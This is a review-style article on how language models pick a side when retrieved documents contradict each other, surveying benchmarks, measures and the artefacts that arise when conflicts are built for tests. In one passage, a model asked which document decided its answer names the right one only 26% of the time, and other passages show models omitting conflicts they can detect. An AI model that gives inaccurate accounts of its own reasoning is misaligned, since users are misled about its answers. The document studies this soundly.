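# How language models choose between documents that contradict each other

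## Conflicting documents and how a model answers from them

People increasingly use large language models to answer questions from documents, such as web pages from a search engine, a firm's internal records, or uploaded files. Two of these documents may give different dates for the same event, or an old page and a new one may give different totals. When this happens, the model usually still answers, and its answer usually matches one of the documents.

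Since about 2021, researchers have studied which document a model answers from when its documents conflict. The strength of the evidence explains only part of the pattern. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that repeating an argument and reordering the documents both change the answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that the name of the source also changes it. To follow these experiments, a reader needs to know how a document enters the model's computation and what the experimenters count as a choice.

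### From question to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The model's context is all the text it has before it starts to answer, including the instructions, the user's question and any documents. The answer also depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The weights store a good deal of factual information, and a model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from them without any document.

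Knowledge stored in a language model's parameters goes stale and is hard to inspect or correct. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore paired a language model with a store of text that people can read and replace, and named the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Their store was the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network called the retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and scored each passage by how closely its list matched the question's. The system joined each of the highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training) to the question and passed the results to a second network, the generator, which wrote the answer.

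This first system combined its passages by an explicit rule. In one of its two versions, the generator worked out the probability of an answer from each passage separately, and the system then added up the results, weighting each by its passage's retrieval score:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z one of the retrieved passages. If two passages disagreed, the one with the higher retrieval score was given more weight, other things being equal, and anyone could look up the difference in weight.

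Simpler systems skip the formula and place the documents in the context with the question, so the network combines them itself. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used plain concatenation with off-the-shelf retrievers, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) treats concatenating the top-ranked documents as standard RAG. Some pipelines add a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved documents. One system in the *ConflictRAG* comparison reranks and then keeps only the top passage, which removes any disagreement between documents but does not ensure that the remaining passage is right. When several documents share one context, there are no explicit document weights to inspect, so researchers have to infer each document's influence from the answers or examine the network's internals.

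A model still uses its parametric knowledge when it is given documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a program that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero.

### Conflict between documents and conflict with memory

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a 2024 survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues, sorts conflicts into three kinds by where the contradictory information comes from. In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the context give incompatible answers to the same question. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers when a user rephrases the question, without any documents involved. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same division,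 so these terms seem to have become standard.

A mistaken document can contradict both another document and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran the query "When did season 5 of prison break come out?" through Google Search. One result correctly stated that this season of the television series premiered on April 4, 2017 and concluded on May 30. Another gave May 30 as the release date, apparently confusing the last episode with the first. The two pages conflict with each other, and if a model learned the April date in training, the mistaken page also conflicts with its parametric knowledge. If the retriever had missed the correct page, only the conflict with parametric knowledge would remain. A model whose training data ended in 2016 would have no stored date, so only the conflict between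 documents would arise.

So the same pair of pages can pose different problems to different models. Experimenters deal with this by first asking the question without any documents and recording the model's answer, which they call its prior answer. Schuster and colleagues instead wrote conflicting documents about fictional people, buildings and organisations, on which no model should have a meaningful prior answer.

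### Why documents disagree, and how often

Falsehood is only one reason documents disagree, and it may be a minor one. Cattan and colleagues collected search results for 458 queries and had trained annotators label how the results for each query related to each other. Some pages were out of date. For example, Google returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38 as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage. Other queries returned conflicting opinions or research findings. Some returned different answers that were all correct, as when whether a car or public transport is faster depends on the city. The annotators found misinformation in only five cases, which the researchers attribute partly to search engines ranking poor pages lower. They also warn that these counts reflect how they chose the queries and do not measure how often each kind of conflict naturally occurs.

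*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used the model GPT-5.6-Sol to sort about 400 conflicts between paired sources into changes over time, differences in scope or definition, differences in measurement, and direct disagreements in reporting. Only in direct disagreements must one of the sources be wrong.

Whether a model is right to choose one document depends on why the documents conflict. For the Prison Break question, a good answer gives the April date and ignores the mistaken page. For a count that has changed, it gives the latest figure, and for a disputed question, it describes the dispute.

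*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 25% of unambiguous questions return conflicting results from Google. Later work still cites it for how often conflicts occur. Its dataset, QACC, uses only questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous in an earlier collection, AmbigQA, and includes up to ten search results for each. A question has conflicting contexts if answering it from each result alone produces at least two different answers.

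The annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. Twelve of the 41 who took an entrance exam passed. Each question went to one worker, who saw the question, the search results and the websites they came from, and recorded whether more than one answer was possible, which results supported which answer, which answer was correct, and why. To check the annotations, one of the researchers redid 50 questions. The two sets of judgements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615 on whether a conflict existed (kappa discounts agreement by chance, and equals 1 when two annotators always agree). The researcher and the workers chose the same correct answer 88% of the time.

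In the three parts of the dataset, 29% of 394 questions, 19% of 303 and 25% of 813 involved conflicts, or about 25% overall. Almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" involved conflicts, compared with about 20% of those beginning with "who". The overall figure is based on single judgements of moderate reliability, so I would not rely on its second digit.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflict is looser than logical contradiction, since they wanted to catch any result that could mislead a model. But *ConflictScore* (2026) cites the 25% as a rate of "contradictory evidence". The contexts in QACC were Google's snippets, the short extracts under each link, and Cattan and colleagues found that snippets often leave out what would reconcile two pages. For "When did Toyota first come?" the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles showed that each year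 was the date of a different event in the company's history.

Other counts based on AmbigQA vary widely. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) searched only Wikipedia and found that other Wikipedia text contradicted 4.0% of AmbigQA examples. In a random sample of 700 Wikipedia facts from the same study, people confirmed 23 contradictions, or about 3.3%, which is a lower bound because the search software can miss some. The detector in *ConflictRAG* flagged a conflict in about 68% of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, but these were ambiguous questions, which invite several answers. Of the three, QACC is the closest match for a system that feeds Google snippets to a model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the web contradicts itself.

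### Measuring which answer wins

In these experiments a model "picks a side" when it outputs one of the conflicting answers, or when it gives one of them a higher probability than the other. The second criterion is finer, and experimenters usually apply it with a forced choice. The prompt contains the documents, the question, a list of permitted answers, say A for April 4 and B for May 30, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. The experimenter then looks up the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". In a made-up example, these are 0.48 and 0.12, and the remaining 0.40 is spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20.

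The table carries the Prison Break example further. All its numbers are made up.

| Documents in the context | P(April 4) | P(May 30) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior answer) | 0.60 | 0.40 | April 4 |
| Correct page, then mistaken page | 0.80 | 0.20 | April 4 |
| Mistaken page, then correct page | 0.40 | 0.60 | May 30 |
| Correct page and two copies of the mistaken page, average over all orders | 0.35 | 0.65 | May 30 |

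An order swap, which shows the same two pages in reverse, separates the effect of position from the effect of content. With the correct page first, the probability of April rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and an experimenter who ran only this order might credit the page's content. The average over both orders is 0.60, exactly the prior, so the whole rise came from position, which added 0.20 to the answer on whichever page came first. Adding a copy of the mistaken page lowers the average for April from 0.60 to 0.35, and the experimenter can attribute this shift of 0.25 to the copy.

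Schuster and colleagues isolate the effect of a named source by the same subtraction. They present a conflict without source names, present it again with them, and take the difference in the probability of answer A, using both orders throughout. Naphade compares the probabilities with and without documents, and averages the size of the change over all questions, ignoring its direction:

plasticity = (1/n) Σ | P(Yes | question, documents) − P(Yes | question) |

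That study asks yes-or-no questions, hence the "Yes". If the two orders in the table were two test items, plasticity would be 0.20, even though the changes cancel out. Plasticity therefore measures how far answers move, not whether they move towards the better evidence.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes after a given change to the context. It is a cruder measure but easier to understand. In the table, adding the two pages flips the prior answer in one order out of two. The flip rate counts a drop in an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.95 to 0.55, so it helps to report probabilities as well. Naphade also reports a flip threshold, the average number of opposing documents needed to reverse an answer. This average includes only the questions on which the answer reversed, so it can be low even when many answers never changed.

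A forced choice also prevents a model from answering that the sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues checked for this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". They caution that free-text answers or step-by-step reasoning could give different results.

### When a shortcut is reasonable

Some of the cues that move these probabilities deserve weight, most clearly agreement between documents. Suppose that three pages each give the right date 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that only two dates are possible, both equally likely initially. If two pages give May and one gives April, the probability of May is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 0.70. With many possible wrong dates, the majority would be even more likely to be right, since independent errors seldom produce the same date.

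People reason this way too. The reason QACC annotators gave most often for choosing one conflicting answer over the others was that more of the search results supported it.

If the second May page is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence, leaving one page for each answer, and the probability of May falls back to 0.50. Database researchers studied this problem well before it arose with language models. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes how copying inflates the vote for a value when a system only counts sources. *Data Fusion* (2015) adds that overlap alone does not prove copying, because accurate sources will share many true values anyway. Shared false values are better evidence, and its method uses them to estimate the probability of copying before it counts votes.

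A model's tendency to favor the first document is harder to justify. When a pipeline orders documents by retrieval score, coming first is evidence that a document is relevant to the question, but hardly evidence that it is true. When an experiment shuffles or swaps the documents, their order is evidence of neither.

Whether a model could detect a copy depends on what the context contains. Naphade deliberately left web addresses and publication dates out of the documents so that only the text could affect the model's answer, but from text alone, two similar paragraphs may come from one source or two. In their test of repetition, Schuster and colleagues showed the same table twice under the same social media username, so the model could tell from the context that the second copy was not a new source.

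## One-sided answers that leave the conflict unmentioned

An answer that gives one name or one date looks the same whether or not the documents agreed. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted contradictory sentences into collections of news articles to measure how often models mention a disagreement without being asked. In one test, a sentence in one article named John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax, and a sentence in another named John Ashwren. The band and both singers are fictional. The prompt contained the articles and asked for the vocalist's name.

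The researchers wrote similar conflicts about a newspaper's editor, a company's chief executive and an organisation's chairman. The study's main aim was to see which languages models prefer, so they varied the languages as well as the names, which produced 2,400 conflicting queries for each of 12 models. They ran each query with about 1,000 words of news and again with about 25,000.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 short cases. In the 2,400 long cases it gave a single name 2,385 times, both names 13 times and neither name twice. No model gave both names in more than 23 of the short cases (just under 1%). Longer text mainly made some of the smaller models give neither name, as Yi-1.5-9B did in 1,316 of its long cases. Results were similar for a further 600 queries per model in which both sentences were in the same language.

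The prompt affected these figures a good deal because it ended with the sentence "Answer with only the full name." A model that named both singers and explained the problem would have broken that instruction. Östling and Kurfalı therefore repeated some of the tests without the instruction. The table gives the number of answers, out of 3,000, that contained both names.

| Model and length of text | With the instruction | Without it |
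|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 reported both names in 37% of the short cases, up from almost none. It still gave only one name in the other 63%. Östling and Kurfalı describe the models as failing to detect the conflict, but they only scored whether both names appeared in the output. The results show only that models usually do not report a conflict and that the requested format strongly affects how often they do. They also ran the reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before answering) at the lowest effort setting, and they warn that higher settings may give different results. Some of the conflicts are not strict contradictions, since a newspaper can have two editors, but an answer with one name would still be incomplete.

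Questions with only two competing answers may also be hard for models. *Who's Who* (2024) gave models all the conflicting passages for a question without telling them that the passages conflicted. The models generally scored better on questions with more conflicting answers, which the researchers take as a sign that models are less sensitive to subtle conflicts.

### When the prompt asks about the conflict

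Models do much better when the prompt asks about the conflict. Naphade's GroupQA dataset pairs yes-or-no questions on contested topics with web paragraphs from both sides, about nine per question. When asked whether each document supported "Yes" or "No", models flagged the conflict more than 89.8% of the time and gave the right stance for a document more than 76.2% of the time.

For comparison, a model that always reported a conflict would score 100% on detection, because every GroupQA question comes with at least one document on each side. Guessing would get about half of the stances right. Naphade found that stance accuracy was especially low when nearly all the documents took the same side, which is when a single dissenting document is easiest to overlook.

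*Solving versus Verifying* has the controls that GroupQA lacks. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) started from 91 short tax cases with known answers and inserted a contradictory sentence into many of them. In one case, a couple files separately in 2017, and the new sentence has them filing jointly that year. The researchers asked a model for the tax due, or for an empty value if the facts did not determine it. In a separate call, they gave the same model the same case and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent.

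On the 108 contradictory cases, the four models that were accurate on clean cases returned the empty value at most 15% of the time. In 63–76% of cases they returned the answer to the original case, as if the inserted sentence were absent. When asked to check the facts, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. The flags were selective, since withholding the answer whenever the check reported a contradiction lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

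The models did use the empty value when the researchers deleted a necessary figure, such as a taxpayer's income, and returned the original answer less than 2% of the time. They therefore probably don't simply avoid empty answers. The calculation can't proceed without an income, but it can proceed with either of two conflicting filing statuses. The contradictions were within a single case description, so the study is only indirect evidence about separate documents.

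These models can find a contradiction when prompted to check for one, even if their answers leave it out. But the checking and answering results come from separate runs with different prompts, and a model may compare the documents only when the prompt calls for it. Measurements inside the network are needed to tell whether a model missed the contradiction while answering or noticed it and withheld it. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) reports internal signals that track which document a model answers from, even when the answer does not mention the other.

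Assefa and Cho also tested a prompt that tells the model to describe any disagreement before answering. Their main model was very small, with 0.8 billion parameters. It acknowledged the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 responses, and in 22.4% it described the conflict and left it unresolved. In other responses it described the conflict and then gave one document's answer. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement. Because the model is so small, these results are weak evidence of how larger models would respond to the same instruction.

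Models also miss many contradictions when finding them is the whole task. Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models, prompted to look for contradictions, found about 60% of those the researchers had inserted into documents.

### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid a one-sided answer by declining to choose. Schuster and colleagues allowed for this in their test by adding the option "Can't be answered". Each prompt held two tables with different but equally plausible values for the same attribute, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and the researchers showed the tables and options in all six possible orders. When the prompt did not name the sources, nothing in it favoured either value, so "Can't be answered" was the correct option.

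Most of the 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) gave that option little probability. Seven of them gave it less than 3% on average when no sources were named. The table shows six of the 13. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | "Can't be answered", no sources named | Sources named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
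| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These are average probabilities, so 59.4% does not mean that Qwen2.5 32B declined 59.4% of the questions. Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo-2 32B are the same size but are at opposite ends of the table, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

Naming the sources gives a reader some reason to prefer one table, for example when one comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user, so the probability of declining should fall. It fell for Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma-3 27B but rose for the other two Qwen models listed in the table, and it hardly changed in most of the 13 models. The probability of declining therefore seems to depend on something other than how well the prompt supports an answer.

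An earlier study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), found that its three closed models, available only through their developers, tended to express uncertainty when given conflicting evidence. This does not contradict the results of Schuster and colleagues, who tested only open-weight models.

### Asking which document decided the answer

A user with a one-sided answer could ask the model which document it depended on. Naphade tested how far such a reply can be trusted. For 200 GroupQA questions, the study gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents and asked for the number of the one that would be "most impactful if removed". It then removed each document in turn, recomputed the probability of "Yes", and recorded which removal changed it most:

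k = argmax_j | P(Yes | q, D \ {d_j}) − P(Yes | q, D) |

Here q is the question, D is the full set of documents, and D \ {d_j} is the set without document j. argmax_j selects the j that gives the largest change. Removing each document in turn like this is called a leave-one-out test. In a made-up case with three documents, the probability of "Yes" is 0.70 with all of them, 0.68 without the first, 0.55 without the second and 0.74 without the third. The changes are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.04, so the second document is decisive.

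The document that Llama-3.1-70B named matched the leave-one-out result on only 26% of the questions. That is better than random guessing, which would match on roughly 11% because each question had about nine documents.

Part of that error may come from the test itself. If two documents make the same argument, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither looks decisive even if the two together settled the answer. Llama-3.1-70B also had a plasticity of only 0.0074, meaning its answers barely changed when it received documents, so the document ranked first may be only slightly ahead of the second. The 26% is an uncertain estimate of how accurately the model reports its own reasons, but it is low enough that a user should not treat the document the model names as the basis of its answer.

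### Scoring longer answers

Short answers are easy to score because they contain either one name or two. A report of several paragraphs may mention one disagreement and leave out others. *ConflictScore* handles this by having a language model split the response into single factual claims and compare each claim with each document separately. The model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The method then computes two numbers:

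CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document / all claims

CS-R = the average over claims of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

D⁺ is the set of documents that support a claim, and D⁻ is the set that contradict it. Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose a model has the two Prison Break pages and answers that the season premiered on April 4. One page supports this claim and the other contradicts it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5. If the model instead answers that one page gives April 4 and the other gives May 30, each page supports part of the claim. *ConflictScore* counts partial support as support, so both scores fall to 0 if the software treats the sentence as one claim. Earlier measures such as FActScore would give the first answer a perfect score, because they count a claim as supported if any document supports it.

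The scores depend on the labels, so the researchers tested the labelling on 2,293 items from existing datasets, about half of which contained a conflict. With Gemini-3.5-Flash as the labeller, the method caught 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported conflicts in about 2% of the other items. The researchers attributed 28 of the 50 errors they examined to incorrect labels in the original datasets. Asking about one claim and one document at a time seems to make detection fairly dependable.

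They then scored three models on a writing task. Each model received conflicting web passages on 100 contested questions and wrote a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt did not mention conflict, another briefly advised the model to hedge, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information and noting conflicts explicitly. The table gives the average CS-C.

| Model | No advice | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
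|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims in these reports had documents both for and against them. Advice made little difference, and Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules than with no advice.

Fewer than half of the claims may have been overconfident. The researchers point out that the detailed rules may lead a model to write that one source reports X and another reports Y. If the software splits this into two claims, each can count as one-sided, although the passage describes the dispute fairly. CS-C also leaves out invented claims, because a claim that every relevant document contradicts has no supporting document and so does not count as conflicting. CS-C therefore has to be read alongside an ordinary measure of factual accuracy.

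The researchers also used *ConflictScore* to give models feedback. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with ten Google results for each question. When *ConflictScore* detected conflicting evidence behind an answer, the model received that information and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points across the four models, a larger gain than from a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence. Among the questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed about 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

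One of the answers that got worse after the feedback was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It changed its answer because several retrieved documents stated that chewing it is also an offence.

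## How test conflicts are built and how the construction skews results

Researchers constructed most of the conflicts in these experiments. Östling and Kurfalı invented a band and two singers, and Sadowski and Chudziak added false sentences to tax cases. Liu and colleagues sort earlier test sets by method: some researchers swap names in true passages, some have a language model write the false document, and some use rule-based templates. Others collect contradictory web pages or change facts about fictional people. Every method leaves traces in the documents, such as a garbled sentence or unusually direct prose, and researchers can easily mistake a model's reaction to these traces for a judgement about evidence.

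### Swapping a name in a true passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated entity substitution. Their software found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaced that answer wherever it appeared in the accompanying passage. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

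Using software to replace the answer in a passage is cheap and needs no human labeling, because the software records which name it inserted. Researchers can choose the replacement to suit the test. Another answer of the same type from the same dataset creates an ordinary conflict. A different name for the same entity creates no conflict, so it shows how much a harmless edit affects the model. An answer of the wrong type creates deliberate nonsense, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven.

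To check the edits, people graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind. They found the answer grammatical in 98% of the original passages but in only 84% of those with a same-type replacement. Grammar is also a lenient test, since a grammatical passage can still describe a historically impossible event, such as a war between the US and Taiwan in 1917. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review, notes that damaged grammar can lower a model's performance whether or not the facts conflict.

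The resulting false conclusion is that models stubbornly ignore documents. Longpre and colleagues measured stubbornness on questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, using the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers, which were common in their experiments. Suppose one model gives the original answer 3% of the time, the substitute 7% of the time and something else 90% of the time, while another gives the original 30% of the time and the substitute 70%. Both have a ratio of 0.3, but only the second is mostly following the passage.

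*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* tests the substitution method directly. The researchers replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the US capital, which left the sentence placing the Washington Monument in London. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. It may have ignored the document, or it may have treated "London" as a mistake because the rest of the sentence was about Washington, as a careful human reader might. Larger models kept their prior answers more often than smaller ones from the same series, and the researchers suggest that the larger models were better at noticing the incoherence. If so, researchers who use substitution can mistake a model's ability to spot a bad edit for resistance to evidence.

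### Documents written by a model

The same study replaced the edited passages with documents that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. First, the model under test answered a question without documents and wrote a short background passage supporting its answer. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, it named Demis Hassabis. The researchers changed the answer to Jeff Dean, and ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting the new answer. A separate classifier then checked that each passage supported its answer, and it was 99% accurate in a manual review of 200 examples. Finally, the model read its own passage and answered again, and the researchers dropped any question on which it changed its answer.

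The questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions need several steps of reasoning. The filters depended on each model's answers, so every model had its own test set. They left 9,544 PopQA questions for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, so differences between the two models' results may be partly due to the different questions.

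One false passage written by ChatGPT says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the official government website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. Models readily accepted documents like this. When both documents opposed its prior answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of the PopQA cases in which it chose a side. The researchers tested the same models on both generated and edited false documents, so the difference in persuasiveness must come from the documents. This is good evidence that models had seemed stubborn partly because of the editing.

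The new documents were coherent, but they also answered the question more directly than real pages usually do. Within a few lines, the Néma passage gives the false answer in its first sentence, repeats it and claims official backing. The classifier had removed passages that supported their answer only loosely. Tests with such documents could therefore lead researchers to the opposite false conclusion, that a model will accept almost any claim in a document. Schuster and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models preferred text generated by a language model.

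The tested model wrote the supporting documents, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing ones. When the two appear together, a preference for the remembered answer could therefore be partly a preference for the model's own writing, except when the tested model is ChatGPT. The last filter also kept only answers that the model held firmly, which probably makes prior answers look more influential than they are for an average question.

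### Conflicts collected from the web

Tests built from real web pages avoid both garbled sentences and falsehoods written for the test. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA by turning each question into two opposite statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and searching Google for both. Naphade used nearly the same procedure for GroupQA. For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) instead reused pages from the TREC Health Misinformation tracks, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

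| | ConflictingQA | GroupQA | HealthContradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 238 | 1,635 | 81 |
| Documents | 2,208 paragraphs | 15,058 paragraphs | 1,840 whole pages |
| Average length | 365 words | 384 words | 2,347 words |
| Who wrote the questions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | TREC organisers |
| Who labelled each side | Claude Instant and GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | NIST's human assessors |
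| Known right answer | No | No | Yes |

The ConflictingQA figures are for LLaMA-2 Chat because Wan and colleagues also filtered by model, discarding each paragraph for which the tested model's answer did not match the label. This prevents a misreading from counting as a preference, but it also removes paragraphs that are hard for the model to interpret. They kept only the part of each page that best matched the question and dropped pages that matched poorly, so the set cannot show how a model treats strong evidence that uses different vocabulary from the question.

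When a language model decides which side a document takes, its mistakes become errors in the test's labels. Both web sets required two models to agree on the label, although the appendix on GroupQA mentions only GPT-4o-mini. Requiring agreement removes some errors, but two models can misread a page in the same way. One of the models that Naphade tested, listed as Gemini-2.5-FL, is from the same family as one of the labellers, so its score for recognising a document's side may partly measure how much the two related models agree.

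Naphade checked 100 labels by hand and confirmed 99 of them. But the labels describe whole pages, and the software then cut each page down to the paragraph most similar to the question. A page may argue against a claim while that paragraph only introduces the subject. Wan and colleagues' extra filter would catch many such cases because it tested the paragraph itself.

### Why weak documents matter in GroupQA

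The labelling models also rated every GroupQA document as strong, medium or weak, according to whether it offered citations, data or expert testimony. They rated most of them weak, especially those arguing for "No".

| Rating | "Yes" documents | "No" documents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,019 | 394 |
| Medium | 1,815 | 504 |
| Weak | 4,594 | 6,732 |

About 75% of the documents (11,326 of 15,058) were rated weak. Naphade left the ratings out of the experiments because they are subjective, but they still affect how to read the comparison between distinct and repeated evidence. In that comparison, one set of prompts adds different documents that oppose the model's prior answer, and the other adds paraphrases of a single opposing document. Overall, the paraphrases changed more answers.

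That comparison is informative only if the distinct documents contain distinct evidence. One GroupQA question asks whether the diamond industry contributes to development in mining regions. A printed example of a weak "No" document is a bibliographic reference to an article on diamond mining and rice growing in Liberia, and the reference contains almost no information about the question.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a clear document doubles the odds of "No" and a weak one multiplies them by 1.1. One clear document and three independent weak ones multiply the odds by 2 × 1.1³, or about 2.7. One clear document and three paraphrases of it should only double the odds, because the paraphrases add no evidence. Four independent clear documents would multiply the odds by 16. Using weak documents therefore reduces the advantage that independent evidence should have over paraphrases from a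 factor of 8 to a factor of about 1.3.

Other differences, such as writing quality, can easily outweigh an advantage that small. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases in clean prose, while the competing paragraphs were scraped from web pages. The problem may be worse than the overall figure of 75% implies, because the four main models leaned towards "Yes" on average before they saw any documents. The opposing documents therefore probably came more often from the "No" side, where 88% were weak.

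None of this justifies following the paraphrases, but the comparison does not show that models prefer repetition to good independent evidence. An experimenter could test that by matching the documents for strength of evidence and having the model that wrote the paraphrases rewrite the distinct documents too.

### Health questions with a known answer

HealthContradict avoids model-made labels. Each question has an answer backed by scientific evidence, and human assessors judged which answer each page supported. For example, the answer to "Can coffee help you lose weight?" is yes, and the dataset pairs a page recommending green coffee with one that dismisses the idea. Zhang and colleagues kept every question that had at least one pair of "yes" and "no" pages, and used each page only once.

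This produced 920 pairs but only 81 questions, about 11 pairs per question. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, describe the set as 920 yes-or-no questions, which overstates its variety. Without documents, a model answers only 81 different prompts, and each answer is counted once for every pair attached to the question. Zhang and colleagues' significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so their very small p-values probably exaggerate how sure we can be that a result would hold for new questions.

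The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would get that score without reading anything. A model that trusted any sceptical page would also seem good at finding the truth. The imbalance lowered the score of Llama-3.2-1B, which mostly answered "yes". It scored 28.6% with only the correct page and 26.0% with only the incorrect one. To offset the imbalance, Zhang and colleagues also report macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight.

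Small choices in the set-up can even reverse a result. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding the correct page lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 77.9% to 70.0%. When Han and colleagues tested the same model on the same dataset, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8%. They sent each prompt as a chat message and scored only a held-out part of the data, and either choice could explain some of the gap. Researchers should check that the drop persists under a different prompt format before concluding that correct evidence confuses a model.

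### Changed facts about fictional entities

Schuster and colleagues took their fictional entities from an existing collection, NeoQA. They copied 373 of these entities, changing one attribute in each copy, such as date of birth or headquarters. Software shifted numbers by up to 20% or by a fixed amount, and a language model suggested alternatives for attributes such as profession. One of the researchers checked all the alternatives and removed implausible ones, such as a married child. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs, each presented as two Markdown tables (plain-text tables of labels and values).

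The design rules out prior answers and gives both versions the same layout, so the model can't favor one for being better written. Because the pairs come from structured data, the researchers also know exactly where the versions differ and do not need a model to label the differences.

The tables leave out nearly everything that makes real documents persuasive. They contain no reasons, quotations or data to weigh, and no version is true. The set can therefore show which of two equally supported claims a model favours, and how a label or a repeated table shifts that preference, but not whether the model would find the better evidence if there were some.

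### Combining several kinds of conflict

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, criticise entity substitution for changing a name while leaving the rest of the passage unchanged. Their alternative, ContextConflict, has 5,781 items drawn from ten existing datasets and sorted into six types.

| Type of conflict | Items | Average documents per item | Share needing several steps to detect |
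|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,004 | 2.66 | 37.1% |
| Inferential (faulty reasoning) | 787 | 5.66 | 25.4% |
| Temporal | 960 | 2.26 | 93.5% |
| Granularity (different levels of detail) | 1,020 | 5.36 | 7.4% |
| Perspective | 1,010 | 4.48 | 49.5% |
| Ambiguity (shared names) | 1,000 | 2.94 | 0.0% |

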